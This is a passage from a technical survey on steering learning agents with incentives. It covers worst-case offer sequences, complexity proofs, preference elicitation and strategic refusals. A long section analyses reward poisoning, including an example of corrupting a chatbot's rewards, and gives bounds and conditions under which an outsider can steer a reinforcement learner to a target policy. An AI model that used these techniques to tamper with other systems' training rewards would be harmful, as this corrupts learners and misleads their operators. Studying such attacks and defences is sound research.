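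The saving can be much larger. Suppose there are ten steps and ten types. Each type needs 10 for one step and 1 for each of the others, and no two types need 10 for the same step. Stationary offers then cost 100 plus margins. A principal that first offers 1 for every step and raises the offer to 10 only after a refusal pays 19 plus margins.

Stationary offers can also use what the agent reveals if different types end up in different states, as the retailer's customers do after the second visit. In the two-step example, a refusal leaves the agent in the same state, so it can be seen only in the history.

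### Why the cheapest sequence is hard to find

Savas and colleagues prove that the behaviour modification problem is PSPACE-hard by starting from a standard problem called quantified satisfiability. It can be viewed as a game in which a player and an opponent take turns setting variables to true or false. The game comes with a list of clauses, each containing three conditions on the variables, and a clause holds if at least one of its conditions is met. The problem is to decide whether the player can make every clause hold, however the opponent plays.

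In the translation, the agent passes the variables one after another. The principal sets the player's variables by choosing which of two moves to pay for, and chance sets the opponent's variables. Each clause has its own agent type, which starts on a track that misses the target and switches to one that reaches it when some variable makes the clause true. Large rewards prevent the principal from just paying the agent to switch.

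Since the principal does not know the type, it has to make every clause hold however the random variables are set. It can do this within its budget exactly when the player can win the game. A good choice for a later variable may depend on the values of earlier random ones, which can't be determined from the agent's position, so the argument relies on offers that depend on the history.

With stationary offers, the problem is easier but still NP-complete, even if every action has a deterministic outcome. This means that it is NP-hard, but there is a fast way to check whether a proposed sequence stays within a given budget.

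This proof uses the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether a route of limited length can visit every city once. Each city is a state, and moving the agent between two cities requires a payment equal to the distance between them. The last city is the target, and there is one agent type for each of the other cities. Each type will move to the target for the normal payment only from its own city, and from any other city it demands more than the whole budget. The principal does not know the agent's type, so it has to lead the agent through all of these cities and offer the normal payment for moving to the target at each one. In the worst case, the agent accepts only at the last stop, and the principal pays for the entire route.

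The problem remains NP-complete if the principal can reward only one action in each state, even when each type's preferences are the same in every state. A retailer faces this restriction if it can discount only one thing at a time, such as purchases above a certain sum. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether $M$ of some given groups of people can together include everybody. Each person becomes an agent type and each group becomes an action. A type accepts a small reward for an action if the person belongs to that group, and otherwise demands a prohibitively large one. The agent passes through $M$ states and misses the target if it never accepts an offer, so the principal must find $M$ offers such that every type accepts at least one.

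### When one type is always the most demanding

The problem becomes easy if some type $\theta_d$ needs at least as large an offer as every other type for every action in every state:

$$\max_{a'}R_{\theta_d}(s,a')-R_{\theta_d}(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}R_{\theta}(s,a')-R_{\theta}(s,a)\quad\text{for all }\theta,s,a.$$

Savas and colleagues call $\theta_d$ a dominant type. The principal can assume the agent is of this type and solve the two linear programs for known preferences. Any offer that persuades the dominant type also persuades the others, and the resulting sequence has the lowest possible worst-case cost. In the two-step example, neither type is dominant, because A is harder to persuade at the first step and B is harder to persuade at the second.

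The principal can still gain from learning the type. Suppose type A needs 3 for both steps and type B still needs 1 and then 3. Type A is now dominant, and the linear programs give offers of 3 and 3, which cost 6 whichever type the agent is. If the principal instead starts at 1 and raises the offer after a refusal, it still pays 6 to type A but only 4 to type B. Both sequences have a worst-case cost of 6, so the criterion of Savas and colleagues does not distinguish between them, but a principal that expects to meet type B fairly often should prefer the second.

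### Computing stationary offers

Without a dominant type, Savas and colleagues compute the best stationary offers with a mixed-integer program. A variable $X_\theta(s,a)$ is 1 if type $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The program connects these variables to the offers by requiring, for every other action $a'$,

$$R_\theta(s,a)+\delta(s,a)+\bigl(1-X_\theta(s,a)\bigr)M\ \ge\ R_\theta(s,a')+\delta(s,a')+\epsilon,$$

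where $M$ is a large constant. If $X_\theta(s,a)$ is 1, action $a$ has to beat every alternative by at least $\epsilon$. If it is 0, the constant makes the condition hold automatically. Further conditions make every type reach the target and add up what each one costs, and the program minimises the largest of these bills. It needs one yes-or-no variable for every combination of state, action and type, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with their number.

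The program for the retailer with four products and three customer types had 112 yes-or-no variables and took 0.4 seconds to solve. The other test involved a ride-sharing company that wants a driver to be in a certain part of Austin, Texas, at rush hour. The map had 54 regions. One type of driver cared about distance, another about congestion, and the third about both. All three preferred to stay where they were, so the company could not tell them apart without making offers. This program had 937 yes-or-no variables, and the computer ran out of memory after six hours.

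Savas and colleagues therefore also use a faster method, the convex-concave procedure, which gives up the guarantee of finding the best solution. It replaces each yes-or-no variable with a number between 0 and 1. Some conditions then contain products of two unknowns, which standard solvers handle badly. But any product is a difference of two convex (bowl-shaped) functions:

$$uv=\tfrac14(u+v)^2-\tfrac14(u-v)^2.$$

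The procedure starts from a guess and replaces whichever of the two functions causes the difficulty with a linear approximation near that guess. A solver can handle the resulting problem quickly, and its solution becomes the next guess. This repeats until the solutions stop improving. The procedure allows small violations of the conditions at first, but penalises them more heavily as it goes on.

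In the Austin example this took 193 iterations and about 26 minutes. The resulting offers cost at most 1.52 times the optimum. To obtain this bound, Savas and colleagues computed the cheapest offers for each of the three driver types as if the company knew the type, and took the largest of the three costs. No sequence of offers, even one that depends on the history, can have a lower worst-case cost. Not knowing the type, ignoring the history and settling for an approximate solution therefore together raise the company's worst-case cost by at most 52%.

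### Learning preferences from responses

A list of possible agent types may be hard to obtain. Zhang and Parkes assume much less, allowing any reward function whose values stay within some bound. The principal observes the agent's whole policy, offers incentives, observes the new policy and repeats the process. Zhang and Parkes prefer this to asking the agent direct questions, which it may find hard to answer and has no obligation to answer.

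Watching the agent without making offers already rules out many reward functions. In their model the reward depends only on the state, so one can write it as a vector $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix if the agent took action $a$ in every state. The policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

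The vector $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state under $\pi$. The condition therefore means that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$.

These inequalities don't determine how strong the agent's preferences are, because if a reward function satisfies them, so does the same function multiplied by a hundred. A principal that wants to change behaviour needs to know the size of the rewards as well as their pattern. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a five-dollar discount, which is too small to sell a car.

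The principal therefore has to experiment with offers:

1. Choose a reward function that fits everything the agent has done so far. It must also be one for which some affordable offers would produce better behaviour than the principal has seen yet.
2. Make those offers and observe the agent's new policy.
3. Rule out every reward function for which the new policy would not have been optimal under those offers.
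4. If the new behaviour is the best so far, keep a record of the offers that produced it.
5. Stop when no remaining reward function leaves room for a worthwhile improvement.

Suppose the parents of the child who stops at the park guess that an extra hour of television will bring the child straight home. If they offer it and the child still stops, they can rule out every reward function for which an hour would have been enough, including the one they guessed.

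The procedure always ends, because each wrong guess also eliminates a small cube of reward functions around it. But the guarantee allows for an enormous number of rounds, because the cube has sides of about 0.004 with the settings that Zhang and Parkes used, and a problem with 16 states has 16 dimensions. In their simulations, the best method of choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average. It searched for a guess well inside the set of remaining reward functions, together with offers that would work by a wide margin if the guess was right. If such offers fail, they eliminate many reward functions at once. Each average comes from only ten simulated problems, none with more than 16 states.

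A much better guarantee is available when the remaining possibilities always form a convex set, as they do when the principal wants to bring about one particular policy. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, have the principal guess the set's centre of gravity each time. A flat cut through that point leaves at most $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the volume. If there are $n$ unknown rewards, each within a range of length $L$, and the principal needs a precision of $\epsilon$, the number of rounds is at most about

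$$\frac{n\ln(L/\epsilon)}{0.46}.$$

With 20 unknown rewards and a precision of one thousandth of the range, this is about 300 rounds. A grid of the same precision would have $10^{60}$ points.

### Weighing the cost of learning

These methods do not count the cost of the experiments. Reddi and Brunskill (2012), in *Incentive Decision Processes*, minimise the principal's total cost over all rounds, including those spent learning. Their example is a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating and can offer the tenant money each month to turn the thermostat down. The tenant is myopic and accepts any offer at or above a fixed threshold. The landlord does not know the threshold but, unlike the principal of Savas and colleagues, has a probability for each possible value.

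Suppose heating costs the landlord 10 a month at the tenant's usual temperature and 4 at the lower one. The tenant's threshold is 3 or 4, with equal probability, and $H$ months remain.

- If the landlord offers 4 every month, the tenant always accepts, and the total cost is $8H$.
- If the landlord tries 3 first, the tenant accepts half the time, and the total is then $7H$. Otherwise the landlord pays 10 in the first month and 8 in each later month, or $8H+2$ in total. The average is $7.5H+1$.

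Trying the lower offer is better on average when more than two months remain. It saves an average of 5 over a year, but would lose an average of 0.5 in the last month. A landlord who cared only about the worst case would never try it, because a refusal costs money here, unlike in the example with types A and B.

With a longer menu of offers $\delta_1<\dots<\delta_K$, the landlord faces a long series of such decisions. General methods for planning with hidden information can take a very long time, but Reddi and Brunskill found a shortcut. An acceptance lowers the highest possible threshold and a refusal raises the lowest one, so the remaining possibilities always form an interval, from $\delta_i$ to $\delta_j$ say. Within this interval the relative probabilities stay as they were. The interval therefore contains everything the landlord has learned, and there are only $K(K+1)/2$ intervals.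 The lowest expected cost over the next $h$ months is

$$V_h(i,j)=\min_{i\le k\le j}\Bigl[p_k\bigl(c+\delta_k+V_{h-1}(i,k)\bigr)+(1-p_k)\bigl(c_0+V_{h-1}(k+1,j)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the tenant accepts $\delta_k$, $c$ is the cost of heating at the lower temperature, and $c_0$ is the cost at the usual one. Some optimal plan always does its testing first and then repeats a single offer until the end, since information is worth most when there is still time to use it.

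If the principal can choose among $N$ actions to reward, the number of states is on the order of $K^{2N}$. With $K = 20$ possible offers and $N = 5$ actions, that is about $10^{13}$. Reddi and Brunskill propose an approximation in which the principal settles the threshold for one action before moving to the next, starting with the action it likes best. This reduces the number of states to the order of $N^2K^3$, or 200,000 in the same case. Updating the probabilities still takes about $K^N$ operations unless the probabilities have some special structure.

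The approximation costs at most

$$N(c_0-c_1)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\delta_k-\delta_1)$$

more than the optimum, where $c_1$ is the principal's cost when the agent takes the principal's favourite action. To see why, imagine a principal that starts with a high offer for its favourite action and lowers it step by step until the agent refuses. That reveals the threshold, and the principal moves on to the next action with a lower offer. It meets at most one refusal per action and makes each overly generous offer at most once. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so the extra cost per round shrinks towards zero in a long relationship.

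In simulations with three actions and five possible offers, the approximation was indistinguishable from the optimum. A principal that minimised only the current round's expected cost did well over short horizons but badly over long ones. The reverse was true of a principal that identified every threshold before acting.

### Agents that refuse on purpose

All these methods assume that the agent refuses an offer only because it is too low. An agent that looks ahead may refuse in order to get a better offer later.

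If the agent in the earlier example with two types and two steps knows the principal's rule, type B has a reason to refuse the opening offer of 1. It needs 1 for the first step, so accepting would gain it almost nothing. If it refuses, the principal takes it for type A and offers 3, and type B gains 2. Type B then turns down the offer of 1 for the second step, for which it needs 3. The principal can either accept missing the target or raise the second offer to 3 and pay 6 in total, as much as the stationary offers cost. If the principal is willing to raise the second offer, type A also has a reason to hold out.

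An agent that shows it can do something easily gets worse terms from then on, so it avoids showing it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the textbook case, a factory's managers hold back production because the planners use this year's output to set next year's quota.

The principal is better off if the agent is impatient. If the agent values a unit of reward in the next round at $\gamma$ units now, the 2 that type B gains one round later by refusing is worth $2\gamma$ now. The principal can therefore get type B to accept immediately by offering slightly more than $1+2\gamma$ for the first step, as long as it also commits to never raising the last offer. In the worst case, the principal then pays $4+2\gamma$ plus margins.

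With a patient agent, the principal can instead announce offers of $3-2\gamma$ for the first step and 3 for the second, and keep to them whatever the agent does. Type A loses $2\gamma$ on the first step but gains 2 on the second, which makes up for the loss. Type B is willing to take both steps. Neither type gains by refusing, and the principal pays $6-2\gamma$ plus margins.

| Patience $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
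|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first offer after a refusal | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Fixed offers for everyone | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The principal can learn cheaply from a very impatient agent, and it does not need to learn anything about a very patient one. Agents of intermediate patience cost it the most under these two rules. The fixed offers work only if the agent believes it will receive the second payment.

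This solution exists because both types need the same total of 4. The landlord has no equivalent, since a tenant with a threshold of 3 is cheaper than one with a threshold of 4. If a tenant with the lower threshold stays indefinitely, refusing 3 once earns them 4 every month afterwards.

The landlord can still learn the threshold by promising to wait before using it. It makes a single test offer of 3.5. If the tenant refuses, the landlord pays 4 from then on. If the tenant accepts, the landlord also pays 4 at first, and lowers the offer to 3 (plus a margin) only from the $n$-th month after the test. A tenant with a threshold of 4 refuses the test, because accepting would mean a loss of 0.5 and no later gain. A tenant with a threshold of 3 gains 0.5 by accepting and loses 1 a month from month $n$ onwards, so it accepts if

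$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}<0.5.$$

If the tenant values next month at 0.9 of this month, the landlord has to wait 29 months. At 0.99, a discount of about 11% a year, the wait is 528 months, or 44 years. If the tenant does not discount at all, no delay is long enough. So when the tenant is impatient, the landlord can lower its offers after the wait without giving the tenant a reason to lie today. The landlord benefits only if it cares more than the tenant does about what happens after that date.

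Reddi and Brunskill prove that rules which raise offers after refusals and lower them after acceptances get honest answers when there is only one round, but not always when there are more. They leave the design of better rules to future work.

The agent's patience can also help a principal that only wants a certain behaviour and is willing to spend up to its limit. Zhang and Parkes note that a simple rule can then teach a strategic agent the desired policy, if the policy is affordable and the agent is patient enough. Zhang and colleagues explain why in the special case where the agent prefers any offers to none. Such an agent may try to influence which offers it gets, but it does not want the principal to give up on it. Neither result ensures that the principal finds the cheapest offers.

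*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies farsighted agents in a broader model, in which the principal and the agent both have private information and can both act. Finding the principal's best policy is again PSPACE-hard in general, but it becomes manageable if both sides learn at the end of each round everything that was hidden during it. The algorithm for this case works backwards from the last round, as DFAR does, tracking which pairs of total rewards the principal can bring about for itself and the agent. The time it needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$.

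The resulting policies depend on the history because the principal has to remember what the agent did in order to reward or punish it later. Gan and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when the principal influences the agent through information, computing even an approximately optimal stationary strategy is infeasible unless the agent is myopic.

Their condition fits private information that changes from round to round, such as the day's traffic on a driver's route. It does not fit the types in Savas and colleagues' work or the tenant's threshold, because these stay the same and a principal that learned them at the end of the first round would have nothing left to find out.

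## How large the incentives must be to change what an agent learns

An agent that learns well ends up doing whatever earns it the most reward. A principal who wants it to learn a particular policy therefore has to change the rewards until that policy earns the most. Most research on whether limited changes can do this goes by the name of reward poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with the rewards of a learning system, for instance by reacting angrily when a chatbot that learns from its users is polite.

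In models of reward poisoning, the principal can lower rewards as well as raise them, and a decrease of 1 usually costs the same as an increase of 1. Zhang and Parkes rule out punishments, so their principal can only raise rewards.

For example, a delivery robot might choose between two routes every day. The fast route is worth 1 to it and the quiet route 0, and the principal wants it to learn to take the quiet one.

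### The margin a target policy needs

A bare tie is not enough to steer a learner. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, require the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ to beat every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$. If $\rho^\pi$ is the average reward per round of policy $\pi$ under the changed rewards, the condition is

$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger}\ \ge\ \rho^{\pi}+\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\ne\pi^\dagger.$$

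With 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,048 other policies to compare. But Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state, and there are only 20 of those. (They assume that the agent keeps visiting every state, whatever its policy.)

The check also shows how much to change. Let $\pi_{s,a}$ be the policy that follows the target everywhere except in state $s$, where it takes action $a$, and let $\mu_{s,a}$ be the share of its time that it spends in $s$. With all averages computed from the original rewards, the principal can lower the reward of each unwanted action by

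$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho^{\pi_{s,a}}-\rho^{\pi^\dagger}+\epsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}\right\}.$$

Suppose a deviation raises the agent's average reward by 0.02, the margin is 0.01, and the agent spends a tenth of its time in the state where the reward is cut. The cut then has to be (0.02 + 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.3, because it applies in only one round out of ten.

This recipe works for any target, so with unlimited changes the principal can always meet the condition. It also gives an upper bound on the cost. If $c$ is the smallest cap on individual reward changes under which the target can still win by the margin, then

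$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\max_{s,a}\chi(s,a)\ \le\ c\ \le\ \max_{s,a}\chi(s,a).$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how little the agent's choices affect where it goes next. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the lowest overlap between any two pairs. If the next state never depends on the current state or action, $\alpha$ is 1. If two actions can lead to entirely different states, $\alpha$ is 0 and the lower bound is uninformative, because a small change can add up when an action has lasting effects. For example, a change of 0.01 per round is worth 1 to an agent that stays in the same state for 100 rounds.

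The robot is always in the same state, so $\alpha=1$ and $\chi=1+\epsilon$ for the fast route. The bounds are $(1+\epsilon)/2$ and $1+\epsilon$. The lower bound is exact here because the principal can raise the reward for the quiet route by half the required amount and lower the reward for the fast route by the other half. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) derives similar bounds for agents that discount future rewards.

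A principal that can only pay can also make any policy optimal if it has unlimited money and pays for actions. Payments for being in a state can't always do this. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states, in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. Payments for states alone can't make the agent strictly prefer to stay in both, because it would have to prefer each state to the other.

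### One target or many acceptable ones

When the target is a single policy, the smallest change is easy to compute, as the cheapest offers were. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding the smallest change is NP-hard when the principal accepts any policy that avoids certain actions in certain states. This change may well be smaller than the one needed for a single target policy, but there can be exponentially many acceptable policies. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of almost $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ of the minimum size, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions.

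The difficulty disappears if actions do not affect where the agent goes next. In each state, the principal then picks the acceptable action with the highest reward, raises that reward, and lowers every unwanted reward above a certain level to that level. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of the changes by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the robot, the smallest change is split evenly between raising the quiet route's reward and lowering the fast route's. With two fast routes worth 1 each, it raises the quiet route's reward by about two thirds and lowers each fast route's by about one third.

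### Cuts can be cheaper than payments

The total cost of changing a reward depends on how often the agent takes the affected action, as well as on the size of the change. If the principal changes the reward of a wanted action, it bears that cost every time the agent takes the action. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards of wanted actions unchanged and lower those of unwanted ones. The principal then incurs a cost only when the agent deviates, which a no-regret learner does less and less often.

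Suppose the principal cuts the fast route's reward by 1.1, to −0.1, and the robot's regret over $T$ days is at most $\sqrt T$. Over a million days, the regret is at most 1,000. Each trip on the fast route adds 0.1 to the regret, so the robot can take that route at most 10,000 times, and the principal's total cost is at most 11,000, or 0.011 a day. With the same regret bound, a cut of 2 would lower the maximum total cost to 2,000, because each fast trip would add 1 to the regret.

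A principal who can only pay has no comparable option. If the robot takes the quiet route on all but 10,000 of the million days, it forgoes 990,000 in rewards from the fast route. Its regret is at most 1,000, so payments must have made up at least 989,000. The total has to grow in proportion to time because the robot loses by taking the quiet route every single day. (In games the total can grow more slowly, since the target may be an equilibrium that the players have no reason to leave.)

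Rakhsha and colleagues confirmed the contrast between the two kinds of reward change in a simulation with four states. Changing all rewards could make the target optimal with much smaller changes than lowering only the unwanted rewards. But when the agent learned from experience, the total amount of change grew steadily if all rewards were changed, while the average amount fell towards zero if only unwanted rewards were lowered.

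### A cap on each reward change

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, limit every reward change, up or down, to a size of at most $\Delta$. Their agent is a Q-learner with discount factor $\gamma$ that sometimes tries actions at random and whose learning rate decays in the usual way. They prove that its estimates eventually stay within

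$$\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

of $Q^*$, the true long-run values under the original rewards.

This bound limits what the principal can achieve. Let $G$ be the largest gap, over all states the principal cares about, between the $Q^*$ value of the best action and that of the wanted action. To reverse the order of two actions, the principal can push one estimate up and the other down by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ each. Zhang and colleagues obtain three thresholds:

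- Below $\Delta_1=(1-\gamma)g/2$, where $g$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent ends up with the same policy as it would without interference.
- Below $\Delta_2=(1-\gamma)G/2$, the agent may end up with a different policy, but never settles on the target.
- Above $\Delta_3=(1+\gamma)G/2$, the principal can make the agent follow the target in all but a finite number of rounds.

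The formulas do not settle the cases between $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$. These two values are equal when $\gamma=0$, but when $\gamma=0.99$ the larger is 199 times the smaller.

For the robot, suppose $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking the fast route is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Taking the quiet route once and the fast route from then on is worth $0+0.9\times10=9$. So $G=1$, and the thresholds are $\Delta_2=0.05$ and $\Delta_3=0.95$.

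In this example, the true threshold is a cap of 0.5. With a cap of 0.4, the principal can lower the fast route's reward to 0.6 and raise the quiet route's to 0.4, so the robot still learns to take the fast route. With a cap of 0.6, the principal can reverse those rewards, and the robot learns to take the quiet route. Changing the timing of the incentives cannot lower the threshold, because with any cap below 0.5 the fast route's lowest possible reward is still higher than the quiet route's highest.

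| Cap on each change | General thresholds | This example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | Undecided | Impossible |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | Undecided | Possible |
| Above 0.95 | Possible | Possible |

The upper threshold is higher than necessary here because of how Zhang and colleagues construct the new rewards. They raise the value of the wanted action and lower that of the unwanted one by equal amounts, then work out which rewards would produce those values. For the robot, this raises the reward for the quiet route by about 0.95 and lowers the reward for the fast one by about 0.05. Splitting the reward change evenly between the two routes is enough in this example, but their construction has to work for any MDP.

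A principal that can only raise rewards needs a cap above 1, twice the threshold for one that can also cut them, because it must make the quiet route more rewarding than the fast one without reducing the fast route's reward.

Steering can be slow even when it is feasible. For reward changes that depend only on the current state and action, the bound on the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states, because random exploration may take that long to try everything. Steering can be much faster if the principal also reacts to the learner's current estimates, though this may require a higher cap. The thresholds also suggest how to protect a learner from interference. Zhang and colleagues recommend designing its rewards so that the best action is much better than the rest.

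### A limit on the rewards themselves

Sometimes the limit applies to the reward after the change, as with a rating that must lie between 0 and 1. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that some targets are then unreachable, even if the principal knows the whole MDP.

Their example has two states and episodes of two steps. Staying is worth 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving to the other state is worth 1 in both. The principal wants the agent always to stay. An agent that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.5. If it moves and then stays, it earns at least 0.6, even if the principal cuts the reward for moving to 0. Always staying therefore earns at least 0.1 less than moving and then staying.

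The proof assumes that the principal never changes the rewards of wanted actions, which Rangi and colleagues justify by the need to keep the total cost from growing in proportion to time. Without this restriction, steering becomes feasible in the example. The principal could cut the reward for moving to 0 and raise the reward for staying in the first state to 0.31, so that staying twice earns 0.62. But this would cost 0.12 in every episode that starts there, indefinitely, so the example rules out only steering whose total cost grows more slowly than time.

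A principal who can only increase rewards fails here, however large the increases. Moving already earns 1, the most that any action may earn, so in the last step the principal can at best make staying earn the same.

Rangi and colleagues show that if rewards are unbounded, a principal can steer any learner whose regret over $T$ episodes is on the order of $\sqrt T$ to any target, using total incentives of the same order. The principal does not need to know the MDP in advance.

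### Actions that share features

So far the principal could change the reward of one action without affecting what the agent believes about the others. But many learners generalise from one action to others, which can put a target out of reach even when there are no other obstacles. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions described by features and estimates one weight per feature. It predicts an action's reward by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

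In their example the true weights are (1, 1), and the principal wants the first of three actions.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

If the learner takes action 1 almost all the time and the principal's total changes are small by comparison, the learner correctly estimates the second weight as 1. If it estimates the first weight as $w$, actions 2 and 3 appear to be worth $2+w$ and $2-w$. Whatever $w$ is, at least one of them looks worth 2 or more, so the learner will not stick to action 1. Without action 3, the principal could reach the target by making the learner believe that $w=-2$, which makes action 2 look worthless.

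Paying for action 1 makes matters worse. If payments raise the second weight to 3, action 1 looks worth 3, but the better of the other two looks worth at least 6. The learner credits the payment to a feature that the other actions have twice as much of. This cannot happen when every action has its own reward estimate. Wang and colleagues show that incentives can then reach any target at a total cost that grows more slowly than time.

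Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend this analysis to linear MDPs, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. They call a target attackable if, against any no-regret learner, some strategy makes the learner follow it in all but a vanishing share of $T$ episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. To decide whether this is so, one looks for new rewards $r'$, linear in the same features and with bounded weights, that give the target the largest possible margin:

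$$\epsilon^*=\max\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
Q'_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))&\ge Q'_h(s,a)+\epsilon,\\
r'_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))&=r_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)).
\end{aligned}$$

The conditions apply at every step $h$ of an episode, in every state $s$ that the target policy visits at that step, and for every unwanted action $a$. $Q'$ is the long-run value under the new rewards. The problem is convex, and the target is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*>0$.

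If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the proof constructs a strategy in which the principal gives the learner the new rewards whenever it deviates. A no-regret learner deviates in only a vanishing share of episodes, so the total incentive stays small. For the case where $\epsilon^*$ is not positive, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. If small total incentives could steer it, its value estimates would give a solution with a margin that the program has already ruled out. In this case, small total incentives therefore fail on at least one standard learner, though they may still work on others.

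The program reproduces the earlier results. For the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, it gives $\epsilon^*=0.5-0.6=-0.1$. It can also handle a set of acceptable policies, but only if they all visit the same states. Otherwise the principal must test the policies one by one, and there may be very many.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program's predictions on three simulated control tasks. In one, the principal wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards. These tasks are not linear, so a neural network first learned an approximately linear description of each. When the program predicted success, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted failure, steering failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The prediction for the same task could change depending on which description the network learned, so how easily small incentives can steer an agent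 depends partly on how the agent represents its task.

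## Choosing offers from the state of the learner

A principal who knows how an agent learns can treat the choice of offers as an MDP of its own, with the principal as the decision-maker. The state is whatever determines the agent's current behaviour, such as its value estimates or its policy. The actions are the offers, and the agent's learning rule determines how they change the state.

Consider again the driver who learns by Q-learning whether to cross town, at a cost of 1, for a fare worth 2. Two payments of 1.2 were enough to establish the habit, but a principal that plans over the driver's estimates can do it for less. Let $q$ be the estimate for the trip and $f$ the estimate for the fare, both zero at first. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, an evening with an offer of $\delta$ changes them to

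$$q'=0.5\,q+0.5\,(\delta-1+0.9f),\qquad f'=0.5f+1.$$

The driver makes the trip again only if $q'$ is above zero. On the first evening this takes an offer slightly above 1, say 1.01, which leaves $q$ at 0.005 and $f$ at 1. On the second evening the fare's estimate makes up for most of the cost, and an offer of 0.1 keeps $q$ above zero. By the third evening $f$ is 1.5 and the driver needs no offer. The offers total 1.11 instead of 2.4. Paying more on the first evening would not lower the total, because each extra 0.1 would save only 0.05 on the second.

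*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) applies this idea to repeated games. The principal is another player in the game and influences the learners through its own moves instead of payments. A Q-learner's next action depends only on its current estimates, so the principal can track those instead of the full history of play, which grows without limit. The principal cannot see the estimates, but it can compute them from the actions it observes if it knows the learning rule, the payoffs and the starting values.

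Small mistakes by the principal about the learner's starting values would not matter much. In their model, each time the learner takes an action, the principal's error about the learner's estimate for that action is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, about nine tenths of the error is gone after the learner has taken the action 22 times. The error does not shrink for actions the learner never takes.

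The harder problem is that estimates can take any value, so there are infinitely many states. Arslantas and colleagues round the estimates to a grid and solve the resulting finite problem. This works for small games, but with 100 grid values per estimate, two estimates give 10,000 states and six give $10^{12}$.

### The steering MDP

Huang and colleagues use the agents' policies as the state. Because their learners are Markovian, the learning rule $f$ needs only the current policies $\pi_t$, the agents' own reward $r$ and the principal's offers $u_t$ to produce the next policies:

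$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid\pi_t,\;r+u_t).$$

The rule may involve chance, and the agents' updates may depend on one another. Offers cannot be negative and have a maximum size $U_{\max}$. The principal knows the game and the number of rounds $T$. If it also knows $f$, it looks for the strategy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\eta(\pi_{T+1})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(\pi_t,u_t)\right].$$

Here $\eta$ measures how well the final policies meet the principal's goal, and $c$ is the expected payment to all agents in one round. The steering gap is the highest possible value of $\eta$ minus the value reached. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the principal will pay to reduce the gap.

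Only the final policies count towards the goal. This suits the stag hunt, where players who have passed the tipping point keep hunting together without payment, but it suits other goals less well. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which studies very large populations of learners, points out that if the target is not an equilibrium, the principal must keep paying to stop the agents from leaving it.

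The stag hunt has a simple steering MDP if both players start with the same probability $p$ of hunting and learn by natural policy gradient. Let $x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of hunting. Each round changes them to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,(3p_t-2+u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the offer for hunting minus the offer for gathering. The term $3p_t-2$ is the advantage of hunting in the game itself, which is negative below the tipping point of 2/3.

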